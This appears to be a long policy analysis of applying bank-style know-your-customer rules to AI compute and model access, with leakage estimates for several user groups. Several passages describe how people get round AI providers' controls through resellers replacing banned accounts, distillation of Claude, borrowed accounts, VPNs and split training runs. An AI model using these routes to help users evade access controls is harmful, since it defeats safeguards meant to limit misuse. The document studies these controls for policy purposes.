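Monitoring and reporting continue for as long as the account is open. The bank works out what the account is for and looks for activity that doesn't fit. A café that expects $20,000 a month in card payments and starts receiving $400,000 from abroad should attract attention even if its owner's passport is genuine. The bank then sends the government a confidential suspicious activity report. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, count 3.6 million of these reports in 2022, up from just over 60,000 in 1996. Investigators can use them to combine information from several banks, because a launderer with modest accounts at ten banks may look ordinary to each one.

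### What investigators get from it

Investigators do use the reports. Judge and Kashyap report that, in a US Government Accountability Office survey of staff at the six agencies that use them most, 72% of respondents had used the data to help with existing work. A majority at every agency had used it to start or assist new investigations. The criminal investigation arm of the US tax authority has said that the main subject had a related filing in more than 83% of the cases it recommended for prosecution over three years.

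The 83% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a filing may be a routine report of a large cash transaction, and people who deal in a lot of cash would have one whether or not it helped anyone catch them. Judge and Kashyap conclude more modestly that without these rules, identifying and prosecuting criminals would cost more and succeed less often, which seems right.

### Asking for a company with no name attached

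Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman ran an experiment to test whether firms that form and sell shell companies ask for identification when they should. Shell companies have no real business of their own but can hold bank accounts and property. International standards require the firms that sell them to establish who owns each company. Zimmerman, in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, describes how the researchers posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 of these firms in 180 countries. Each email asked for a confidential company, and the researchers randomly assigned the customer profile each firm received.

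Of the firms' replies, 48% did not demand proper identification, defined as a certified copy of a photo ID. Many of these still asked for some identity documents, but 22% of all replies asked for none.

Counting refusals among the replies makes the firms look more careful than they were. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports on a slightly smaller count of 7,146 approaches, of which about 4,365 received no answer and 747 were refused. Excluding both groups leaves 2,034 replies from firms willing to do business. About 30% of these (616) required no identification, and about two-thirds fell short of the standard.

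A launderer needs only one such offer. By the researchers' count, a customer had to approach 11 firms on average to find one. The number was more than 25 in offshore financial centres and about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD, which had pushed for the rules. In these cases the provider fails to comply with the rules, so the customer doesn't have to evade anything.

Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain much of this. In Zimmerman's data, 9.0% of approaches outside the US led to an offer with no ID when the email mentioned the international standard, against 8.7% when it didn't. Mentioning a familiar enforcer seems to matter more. Among American firms, such offers fell from 11.1% to 7.6% when the email mentioned that the tax authority enforces disclosure.

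The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new laws on company ownership. The share of approaches that produced an offer with no ID rose from 8.7% to 10%, and full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The second round used a different list of firms, so the apparent decline in compliance may not be real, but there was no sign of improvement. Both rounds measured what firms said by email, and some firms might have asked for a passport before completing a sale.

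Banks are supposed to catch what company-formation firms miss. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed real shell companies and requested accounts for them from internationally connected banks around the world. The banks treated companies with signs of corruption or terrorist financing almost the same as harmless-looking ones in replying, offering services and identifying owners. The amount of money on offer also made little difference, which suggests the banks acted more from habit than greed.

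### How much criminal money the rules intercept

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in a 2011 report that the authorities capture 0.2% of illicit money, a widely cited figure. The highest estimate Judge and Kashyap found is Europol's, at 1.1%.

Both depend on guesses about the total, since nobody can count the money that launderers have hidden. The capture rate also leaves out deterrence. Suppose criminals would launder $100 billion without the rules. If the rules deter half of that and the authorities seize $500 million of the rest, the capture rate is 1%. If the rules deter nobody and the authorities seize $1 billion, the rate is still 1%, although criminals launder twice as much.

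Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes a harsher estimate by Ronald Pol, that the rules help recover about $3 billion a year and cost businesses more than $300 billion. The estimate counts only seizures as a benefit. It leaves out the convictions that the reports help secure and any crime that the rules prevent, but those benefits would have to be very large to justify the cost.

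A working check raises the price of a verified account, so a rise in the price of laundering would be better evidence that the banking rules work. Nazzari and Reuter's long review of the research, summarised in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming more difficult or expensive. It did find that the system helps enforce the law against criminal enterprises. The banking evidence is therefore stronger for traceability than for exclusion.

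### Why the duties alone achieve little

Weak enforcement explains some of the failure. For more than a decade after the Bank Secrecy Act took effect, American regulators did not enforce its reporting rules, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, according to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). The penalty also led to more evasion by customers, who split their cash into deposits below $10,000.

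Offshore centres, which had come under heavy foreign pressure to tighten their rules, did better than rich countries in the shell company experiment. The strictness of a country's laws in 2010 accounted for about 17% of the variation in how well its firms complied. Findley and colleagues call this a fairly strong relationship, but most of the variation comes from other things, probably including whether anybody inspects the firms.

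Scrutiny of banks also pushed money laundering towards less supervised businesses, such as money transmitters, according to Judge and Kashyap. Congress extended the rules to these businesses in 1994, but their supervision remained much weaker than that of banks. The same problem would arise with AI if a rule covered large companies but not small hosts.

Banks also have a conflict of interest, because handling launderers' money can be very profitable. Nearly every large American and western European bank has paid fines for laundering violations, sometimes in cases that involved its directors. An AI company that earns money from a reseller's heavy use has a similar reason not to ask too many questions, though a weaker one when the reseller's customers are training a competitor.

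### KYC for computing power

Egan and Heim would apply the banks' duties to companies that rent out the computing power needed to train AI models. Their scheme covers only customers whose total use reaches a threshold, measured in arithmetic operations. They suggested starting at the amount needed to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. The computing provider would have to:

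- identify the customer company, its directors and its owners, and check these details against government registers
- ask what the computing power is for and, where relevant, who is subletting it
- watch for large changes in use, and keep records
- report customers that match a high-risk profile set by the government, such as companies under US export controls.

Providers already count chip-hours for billing, so they can apply the threshold without looking at a customer's data. Providers would get warnings when a customer reached, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who crossed it without passing the checks would lose access.

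A developer could evade the rules by dividing a training run between several providers and staying below the threshold at each, much as some bank customers split their deposits. Egan and Heim want providers to share information to prevent this, although US competition law might limit such sharing. They also expect training runs to be impractical to split, unlike cash, because developers prefer to train on thousands of connected chips in one place.

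The threshold also needs regular revision. Congress has never adjusted the $10,000 limit for inflation, so it covers far more transactions than it did in 1970. A fixed limit for AI would become outdated much faster. If the computing power used for training doubles every six to 12 months, as Egan and Heim expected, it grows between eight and 64 times in three years. A limit that covered a handful of models at first would soon cover many ordinary ones, while some dangerous models trained with more efficient methods would fall below it.

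In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule for companies that rent out servers. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) traces it to a 2021 executive order against foreign hackers who used American servers, and to newer concerns about AI. Providers would collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details, phone numbers and IP addresses, and identify the owners behind the accounts. If a foreign customer used the servers to train a large AI model, the provider would report the expected dates, the computing power and the customer's security practices. The government could make providers close the accounts of malicious hackers, or of customers in countries with a history of sponsoring them. Resellers would have the same duties. Akin's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) adds that providers and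 resellers would certify their compliance every year.

The identity requirement in this proposal has no threshold, so it would apply even to a foreign student renting one small server. It would also affect Americans to some extent, since a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them. The department planned to finish the rule by the end of 2024 but missed that deadline.

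### KYC for finished models

Neither proposal would have caught the distillation campaigns against Claude, because those customers bought answers from a finished model. Egan and Heim exclude the use of finished models from their scheme, and the Commerce proposal concerns rented servers. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* comes closer to a KYC rule for model APIs. It would match users' credentials to categories of output, but it doesn't set out a bank-style system of owner checks and reports to the government.

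Banking law suggests how such a system might treat resellers. A bank may rely on another institution's identity checks only if that institution is also federally regulated and certifies each year, under contract, that it performs them. An AI company with the same duty could serve a reseller's customers only if the reseller identified them and vouched for the result. The networks behind the distillation campaigns could not have done so honestly, but they could have not disclosed that they were resellers, and the AI company would still have needed monitoring to detect them.

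Misuse of AI would also be harder to trace than stolen money. A bank transfer records both ends, so an investigator who finds the money can work back to an account. Malicious software usually carries no record of the model that wrote it, so the AI company would have to connect the attack to a conversation before the customer's name was useful. A bank can also sometimes freeze money before it leaves, while a user has a model's answer as soon as the model gives it.

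Some effects of banking rules would still carry over to AI. A named customer who plans to use a model for months has more to lose than an anonymous one, and a shared reporting system could reveal a group that spreads its requests across several AI companies.

### Governments that restrict the model

A government can also restrict a model instead of asking companies to sort its users. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the Lawfare article concludes that a licensing system exists in practice.

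Export controls normally regulate who may receive something and in which country, so this was access control by government, with a company as the gatekeeper. But the withdrawal applied to every customer, so for those 19 days users couldn't circumvent it with a borrowed account, and foreign ownership made no difference. Hospitals and software companies that depended on the models lost access too. Excluded users could still switch to another model.

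Congress has focused on similar powers. Three major proposals were under consideration in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None of these powers alone would require a company to identify its customers, although a regulator might demand customer checks before allowing a model's release.

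Other bills from 2026 had much the same focus. *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a duty to report models' dangerous capabilities. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) covers the introduction of a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a Senate draft that would add a duty of care for AI companies. That duty might lead to more identity checks than the other proposals, since a company that sold a dangerous capability to anonymous customers could find it hard to argue that it had been careful.

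### Resellers, foreign providers and open-weight hosts

The proposals leave different gaps in coverage.

| Proposal | Resellers | Foreign providers | Hosts of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme | The provider investigates subletting where relevant | Outside the scheme unless their governments adopt it | Covered only if they rent enough computing power to cross the threshold |
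| Commerce Department proposal | They identify foreign customers and certify compliance | Outside the rule unless they resell an American service | American companies that rent them servers identify them if they are foreign |
| Power to block a model | They lose the model along with everybody else | Foreign developers are hard to reach | Copies already downloaded keep working |

The Commerce proposal would also cover some uses of open-weight models. A foreign user who rented an American server to run Kimi K3.1 Pro would have to prove their identity to the server company, even though no AI company was involved. But the server company would have to report only the training of large models, so it could know the user's name without knowing what the model was doing. An American renting the same server would not have to prove their identity, and a foreign user could avoid the check by renting from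 a company outside the US.

Egan and Heim think the US could get other countries to cooperate because American companies own most of the largest data centres and the US has influence over the supply of chips. They think it would be better to persuade those countries and threaten to withhold chips only as a last resort. Allison and Triolo are less sure that allies would welcome a rule made in Washington. French experts had already warned their president that the American plans could expose trade secrets and slow AI development in other countries.

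### What lawful users pay

KYC rules create records that somebody can steal or leak. In 2020 reporters obtained more than 2,500 documents from FinCEN, mostly suspicious activity reports, which are confidential by law.

Retention rules increase the number of people a leak would expose. Suppose an AI service has ten million customers, and two million leave and are replaced each year. If it keeps identity records for five years after an account closes, as banks do, it will eventually hold records on 20 million people, half of whom no longer use it. A provider can reduce the danger by storing only the result of each identity check, but it then loses much of the traceability that distinguishes KYC from an age gate.

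People without the right documents may lose access altogether. Banking law requires banks to have another procedure for customers who can't present a current photo ID, such as checking references or public databases, and lets customers with no fixed address give a relative's address. OpenAI makes no exceptions to its own identity check. An AI law that required identity checks but no such alternatives would be harsher on these people than banking law is.

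Companies sometimes refuse a whole group because checking its members isn't worth the expense. Banks have cut ties with entire low-income countries to reduce their risk, and South Sudan has had trouble getting international finance as a result. AI companies could respond to a know-your-customer duty in the same way, so a developer in South Sudan might lose access to a model without being checked individually.

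Loss of anonymity would probably affect the most people. The US Supreme Court upheld the bank rules in the 1970s, when a bank's records were mostly lists of payments. People tell chatbots about illnesses, marriages and political opinions. A rule that tied those conversations to a verified name and required companies to report suspicious ones would give the government much more personal information than bank statements do. Because bank reports are confidential, a customer may never learn of one or be able to correct a mistake in it. Companies that fear fines also have a reason to report too much, and Judge and Kashyap cite limited evidence that banks may already file a counterproductive number of reports.

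Fixed compliance costs fall hardest on small developers. A programme that costs $500,000 a year would take 0.5% of the revenue of a host that earns $100 million, but 25% of the revenue of one that earns $2 million. If the duty to identify users passed down the chain, as it does for resellers, a two-person company that builds an app on another company's model could also have to do so. The Global Anticorruption Blog raises the possibility that large banks tolerate their expensive rules because those rules keep competitors out. Large AI companies could come to see the same advantage.

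Judge and Kashyap describe a three-way conflict between catching launderers, protecting civil liberties and keeping financial services open to everyone, though they think the current system could improve a good deal before the conflict became unavoidable. For AI, the size of the conflict depends mostly on how many people the rule covers. Egan and Heim's threshold would require detailed checks of only a few large companies. A rule meant to stop one person from getting one dangerous answer couldn't be that narrow, because that person looks like any other customer until they ask.

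## How much an identity rule for AI would stop, by type of user

Under an identity rule, a curious 15-year-old, a scientist in Moscow, a person planning violence and a rival AI company would all face the same check, but they differ in how badly they want access, what alternatives they have and how many times they can try.

No study appears to have measured how an identity rule would affect AI use, so the estimates here draw on evidence from adult sites, social media and the accounts that AI companies have caught. They assume a hypothetical American rule that applies to every company selling access to an AI model from the US, including hosts of open-weight models. Each company must match a government document to a live selfie before opening an account, and may allow only one account per person. It must also refuse minors, residents of excluded countries and anyone it has banned.

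### What carries over from adult sites and social media

Brown and colleagues describe their case as a restriction that was fairly easy to circumvent, on a dominant platform with close substitutes. AI also has close substitutes for most everyday uses, but a check could be harder to get past because an AI company knows more about its users than a pornography site does.

An AI user usually has an account, often a paid one, and every request to a closed model goes through the company's servers. The company can ask for new proof of identity, compare accounts and close those that break its rules. People could regain access to Pornhub with a VPN, but a VPN can't get them past a check that matches their face to a passport.

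These records help only while the company keeps them. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the logs that providers hold to detect abuse. OpenAI keeps API logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can have their content excluded from them. Google, according to its documentation, keeps logs for 90 days as standard and 60 days for some of the most capable models.

Other differences make AI harder to restrict. A visit to Pornhub gives one person a few minutes of video, but a user can save an AI model's answer, pass it on and train other models with it. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this was why distillation appealed to Chinese developers short of computing power, according to AsiaOne. An American model answers a difficult question once, and the developers reuse the answer. A business that wants millions of answers will also pay resellers to get it access, and nobody has a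 comparable reason to buy pornography accounts in bulk.

A downloaded AI model works on its own, unlike a copy of a social network's software, which would be useless without the other users. A joint report published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use is hard to track. It attributes their popularity to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to that of the best models. Businesses that run these models on their own machines are not evading anything, and an identity rule for AI services would not cover them.

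### Estimates for four groups

The estimates use the leakage formula:

reduction = (1 − n)(1 − c − s)

Here n is the share of use that the rule doesn't cover, c is the share of covered use that continues by circumvention, and s is the share that moves to services outside the rule. Each cell in the table gives the value most favourable to the rule, then the least favourable. The results only illustrate what the borrowed numbers would imply if they held for AI, and several of those numbers are guesses.

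| Group | n | c | s | Reduction in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 0.25 or 0.50 | 0.30 or 0.45 | 0.35 or 0.45 | 26% or 5% |
| Ordinary adults in excluded countries | 0.50 or 0.90 | 0.15 or 0.50 | 0.45 or 0.50 | 20% or 0% |
| Individuals banned for seeking help with serious harm | 0 or 0.50 | 0.25 or 0.50 | 0 or 0.50 | 75% or 0% |
| Organisations and states | 0 or 0.50 | 0.75 or 1 | 0 | 25% or 0% |

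### Minors

The favourable values come mostly from the UK. After a year of enforcement, about a quarter of the 100 most popular pornography sites there still neither checked ages nor blocked UK visitors, so n is 0.25. Roughly a third of the children who had encountered a stronger age check had got past one. That figure includes children who did so only once, so c is slightly lower, at 0.30. The value for s is based on the assumption that half of the remaining use moves elsewhere, as it did in the American panel.

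The unfavourable n and c come from the American state laws, which left 49% of use uncovered and 46% of the time spent on Pornhub intact. The unfavourable s comes from a US survey reported by Fortune (2026), in which more than half of the people whom a website had asked to prove their age admitted finding a workaround. The most common were switching to a less regulated site (45%) and using a VPN (22%). These are shares of people, mostly adults, so they are only a rough guide to teenagers' hours.

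The two results, 26% and 5%, are close to the highest and lowest estimates from Australia. One survey there implied that 27% of 14- and 15-year-olds stayed off social media because of the law, and another found a 5% fall in the number of child users. The match is partly coincidence, because the Australian law restricts only accounts. In the American panel, no group of users cut its time on adult sites by more than 15%, so a 26% reduction would require better coverage than those states achieved.

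How many children get around the check also depends heavily on what happens to those who fail it. OpenAI moves accounts that seem to belong to minors to a teen version of ChatGPT, so a 15-year-old who mainly wants help with homework has little reason to borrow an adult's account. Young users have a much stronger reason to borrow one if a companion chatbot shuts them out completely.

### Ordinary adults in excluded countries

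Russians who want a chatbot have legal options. *Yandex's AI surpassed ChatGPT and DeepSeek in popularity in Russia* (www1.ru, 2026) describes a study of the first three months of 2026 by the analytics arm of the mobile operator Beeline. Alisa AI, from the Russian company Yandex, had a share of 67%, DeepSeek 29% and ChatGPT 7%. The shares total more than 100%, probably because some people use several services.

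OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia, so the 7% reached it some other way. The true figure is probably higher, because an operator usually can't see which service a customer reaches through a VPN. OSW, a Warsaw think tank, estimates that at least 40% of Russians use one. ChatGPT's small share may therefore be due as much to good local alternatives as to the block.

The unfavourable n of 0.90 assumes that the Russian shares reflect preference, and that nine in ten users would choose a Russian or Chinese chatbot even if every American one were open to them. Nobody has measured that, and the favourable n of 0.50 is a guess. If American chatbots would have had half the users and only ChatGPT's seven percentage points survived, c would be about 0.15. The favourable s again assumes that about half of the remaining use moves elsewhere and the rest stops, which is generous to the rule because people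 rarely give up chatbots altogether when a free one is available.

The unfavourable c of 0.50 comes from China's 2014 block on Instagram, which about half of the users got past. It could be higher for a service that people can't replace. Telegram's Russian audience fell by only about 1.5% in the first quarter of 2026, according to OSW, although the government had been restricting the app since August 2025. That was before the tightest blocking, in April, when probably only 5% of attempts to connect without a VPN worked. But c could also be lower, because a document check is harder to pass than a location block. The preprint study by Bao and colleagues adds little about Russia or Iran, because more than 80% of the preprints from restricted countries were Chinese.

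If the aim is to withhold American models in particular, a Russian who switches to DeepSeek counts as a success. The rule's effect is then 1 − c, the share of American model use that ends, which would be between 50% and 85%. If the aim is to limit Russians' access to AI in general, the same switching looks like a nearly complete failure.

### Individuals seeking help with serious harm

An identity check does little to prevent a first offence, because a person planning violence usually has a genuine passport and can pass the check. It excludes people only after the company has banned them, so the estimates for this group cover use after a ban.

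A Canadian case shows that a ban can fail to keep a user out when identity is not verified. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the case in a letter to the Canadian government. In June 2025 an automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and OpenAI closed it after human review. The company saw no credible and imminent planning and did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to CP24 (2026). OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it missed a second account, which the company found only after the shooter's name became public.

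Under a limit of one account per verified person, OpenAI would probably have found the second account when the shooter opened it, unless the shooter had used somebody else's identity. It is unclear whether the rule would have saved lives, because O'Leary doesn't describe what the shooter did with the second account. OpenAI's new criteria for contacting the police may matter more, since O'Leary wrote that under them the company would have reported the account it closed in June.

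The favourable estimate for this group assumes the person needs something only the newest closed models can do. Every provider of such models is covered, and no open-weight model has caught up yet, so n and s are both zero. The value of c is 0.25, the sum of two rough rates. The weaker of two document checkers in a US government test accepted about 14% of fakes, and about 11% of the British children who had faced a stronger check had used another person's ID or a disguise.

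The unfavourable estimate assumes that an open-weight model can already do the task. Half of the person's use happens outside covered services, and the other half either continues through a borrowed account or moves to the open-weight model. Whether the figure is closer to 75% or zero therefore depends mainly on the task. For a new way of attacking software, the rule might work for some months. For help with planning a shooting, which doesn't require an advanced model, it may not work at all.

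### Organisations and states

A company that wants to train its model on Claude's answers can't use a weaker model instead, so the favourable n and s are zero and only circumvention matters. Anthropic's experience suggests that circumvention is nearly complete, since resellers replaced each banned account.

However, resellers don't always supply the model they advertise. *KBF* (2026) introduces a test to detect this. The test uses questions about obscure facts near the edge of what the genuine model knows, where different models tend to get different questions right, and compares the answers statistically. It detected all 155 substitutions the researchers set up that would have saved a reseller money, and raised no false alarms when the model was genuine. Among real resellers, it found that seven of 28 connections didn't match the advertised model, and most of the mismatches involved expensive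 Claude models.

If a quarter of resold access is counterfeit, c falls to 0.75. The favourable estimate of a 25% reduction depends only on this assumption. It is probably too high, because the 28 connections may not be typical of those that AI companies buy, and a large buyer can run the same kind of test and drop a dishonest reseller.

A criminal group or a state that wants to attack software has more models to choose from than a company that wants training data, because open-weight models can already build working attacks. The unfavourable n of 0.50 is based on the assumption that such models do half of the work.

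### When one success is enough

Reductions in total use can be misleading because the heaviest users account for most of the total. Among devices in the American panel that visited any adult site, the heaviest third averaged 36.8 minutes a week and the lightest third 0.13 minutes. A rule could halve total use without affecting any light users, such as someone who wants one dangerous answer from an AI system.

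For that person, what matters is the chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a check stops 80% of attempts, a user who tries once has a 20% chance of getting through, but a user who makes ten independent attempts has about an 89% chance of getting through at least once. To keep that second chance to 10%, the check would have to stop about 99% of attempts.

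A person's attempts to get around the rule are rarely independent. Some people will fail every time because they know nobody who would lend them an account and wouldn't know where to buy one. Suppose each attempt has a 40% chance of success for half of the people and no chance for the other half. The average chance is 20%, but only about 50% of people succeed within ten attempts, compared with 89% if everyone has a 20% chance.

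People also learn from their failures, which raises p. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, the pattern of VPN searches after Italy blocked ChatGPT suggested that users regained access after some initial searching. Once a person has found a route that works, the next attempt is nearly certain to succeed. A reseller does the searching once for thousands of customers. But a company that recognises a reseller's accounts can close them all on the same day, so customers who share a route can lose it together.

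Monitoring lowers p, and verified identity can limit N. If monitoring blocks three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, p falls from 0.2 to 0.05, and the chance of success in ten attempts falls from 89% to 40%. Suppose half of all attempts also end in a ban. If a banned user can open another account, the chance stays at 40%. If a verified identity makes the ban permanent and the user has no other identity to try, the chance falls to about 9%, because most users are banned before they succeed. In this example, the identity check doesn't help detect dangerous requests, but it reduces the chance of success by a further factor of more than four by making bans permanent.

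None of this works against an open-weight model that the user runs privately, where N has no limit.

The number of people who try also matters. If 50 people each make ten attempts at p = 0.2, about 45 of them succeed. A better check that lowers p to 0.01 reduces that to about five, but the chance that at least one person succeeds is still 99%. If one success guaranteed a disaster, the better check would barely reduce the risk. But most people with a dangerous answer still can't or won't act on it. If one in a thousand of them carried out an attack, the better check would cut the chance of an attack from about 4.4% to 0.5%. A rule that some people get around can therefore still greatly reduce the danger when an attacker needs more than the answer.

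Biological weapons are the usual example, because an attacker also needs physical materials. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a median answer of 0.3%. The median rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% with two safeguards. One would protect models with private weights against tricks that make them ignore their rules. The other would legally require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and the sequences they request.

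By these forecasts, the two safeguards together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The forecasts are opinions about a hypothetical case and don't show how much each safeguard contributes. The same experts mostly expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Still, customer checks at a DNA company have an advantage over those at an AI company, because an open-weight model can replace a closed one but can't supply DNA.

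### Less use, more time or a name

The estimates so far measure how much an identity rule would reduce use. A government might instead want to delay the spread of a capability or find out who misused it, and the same rule can be much more effective for those purposes.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) argues for delaying potential cyber attackers by giving defenders new AI capabilities on better terms. This approach would rely on identity checks, controls on what the model does for each user, and monitoring. Some of these measures exist, such as lower usage limits for less trusted users. Others need research, including reliable ways to recognise a dual-use request as it arrives and answer it only for authorised people. A rule with this aim has to hold only until an open-weight model matches the restricted capabilities, and it can succeed without reducing anybody's everyday use.

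Organisations are the main threat to a delay. An excluded developer might bring an open-weight model closer by collecting enough answers to train on, a practice called distillation, whereas teenagers on borrowed accounts don't, even in large numbers. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, argued in April 2026 that the abilities of distilled models may not last as companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios. Better detection had not stopped it by September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI reported that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, which was released two months after Kratsios made his argument.

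Tracing can identify users whom access controls have failed to keep out, as it did when Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. A document check might have added little in that case, because it would have recorded the names of the people who completed it for the resellers.

For an individual acting alone, a verified name adds much more. OpenAI evidently needed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's name to find the second account. But a name isn't enough if the conversation log has been deleted. Suppose someone gets help from a model on 1 March and the police connect the resulting crime to AI in mid-May. If the company deletes logs after 30 days by default, this one would have been gone by the start of April, unless monitoring had flagged the conversation and the company had kept it. A rule meant for tracing would therefore have to cover logs as well as identities, which makes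 it more intrusive than a rule meant only to keep people out.

### The best case for identity rules

Small obstacles stop many people who could get past them. Researchers offered Beijing students a free way around Chinese censorship, and nearly half never used it. In the American panel, a fifth of the covered use stopped even though a site without a block was a click away. Most people who might misuse AI on impulse are probably more like these users than like a foreign intelligence service.

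A verified account also costs more to lose. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from Google DeepMind, suggests penalising users who try to evade monitoring or let unauthorised people use a registered account. If access is worth $500 a year to a programmer and lending the account carries a 10% risk of a five-year ban, the expected loss is $250. At the same risk, the expected loss for an anonymous account that costs $2 to replace is 20 cents.

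*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that a provider renting out computing power can trace and withdraw access if it ties that access to a verified identity, a declared purpose and an auditable record. The same holds for access to a closed model.

Identity checks can help honest users too. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that Anthropic presented its checks as part of an appeals process that lets people with flagged accounts prove who they are and avoid suspension.

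### The best case against them

The argument against identity rules is that they burden people who comply and miss the people they target. Suppose ten million people apply for accounts and 100 of them intend serious harm. Even if the rule stops 75 of them, as in the favourable estimate, a check that rejects 10.5% of honest applicants would turn away about 1,050,000 people on their first attempt, or 14,000 for every dangerous applicant stopped. The number of dangerous applicants is unknown, and the ratio would be worse if it were smaller than 100.

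Honest users may also lose accounts for reasons they can't discover. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that Russian passport holders, one of them a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said Anthropic had suspended their accounts after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. If it was, the check excluded a resident of a permitted country and might have let through someone in Moscow with a second passport.

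Stored documents can also leak. Geudens, in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*, cites the November 2026 theft of data on about 1.2 million residents and employees of 82 Belgian municipalities from a recycling-centre contractor's server. The breach didn't involve an AI company or an identity check. Geudens also doubts that restrictions on AI would stop hackers in other countries. This point is stronger because it matches the record of the distillation campaigns.

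*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that access should narrow as a system's capability and potential for harm grow. People could use basic educational tools anonymously, research tools would require registration, and only vetted organisations could use the most capable systems, with full logging. The paper warns against both opening every new capability to everyone and locking down low-risk systems because of fears about the most advanced ones.

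In the example above, if only 2% of applicants wanted the capabilities that require a check, the company would wrongly reject about 21,000 people instead of 1,050,000. If all 100 dangerous applicants also needed those capabilities, the rule would still stop 75 of them, wrongly rejecting 280 honest people for each one stopped. But some dangerous applicants would be content with the anonymous tier, and this is more likely for a person planning a shooting than for one trying to make a virus.
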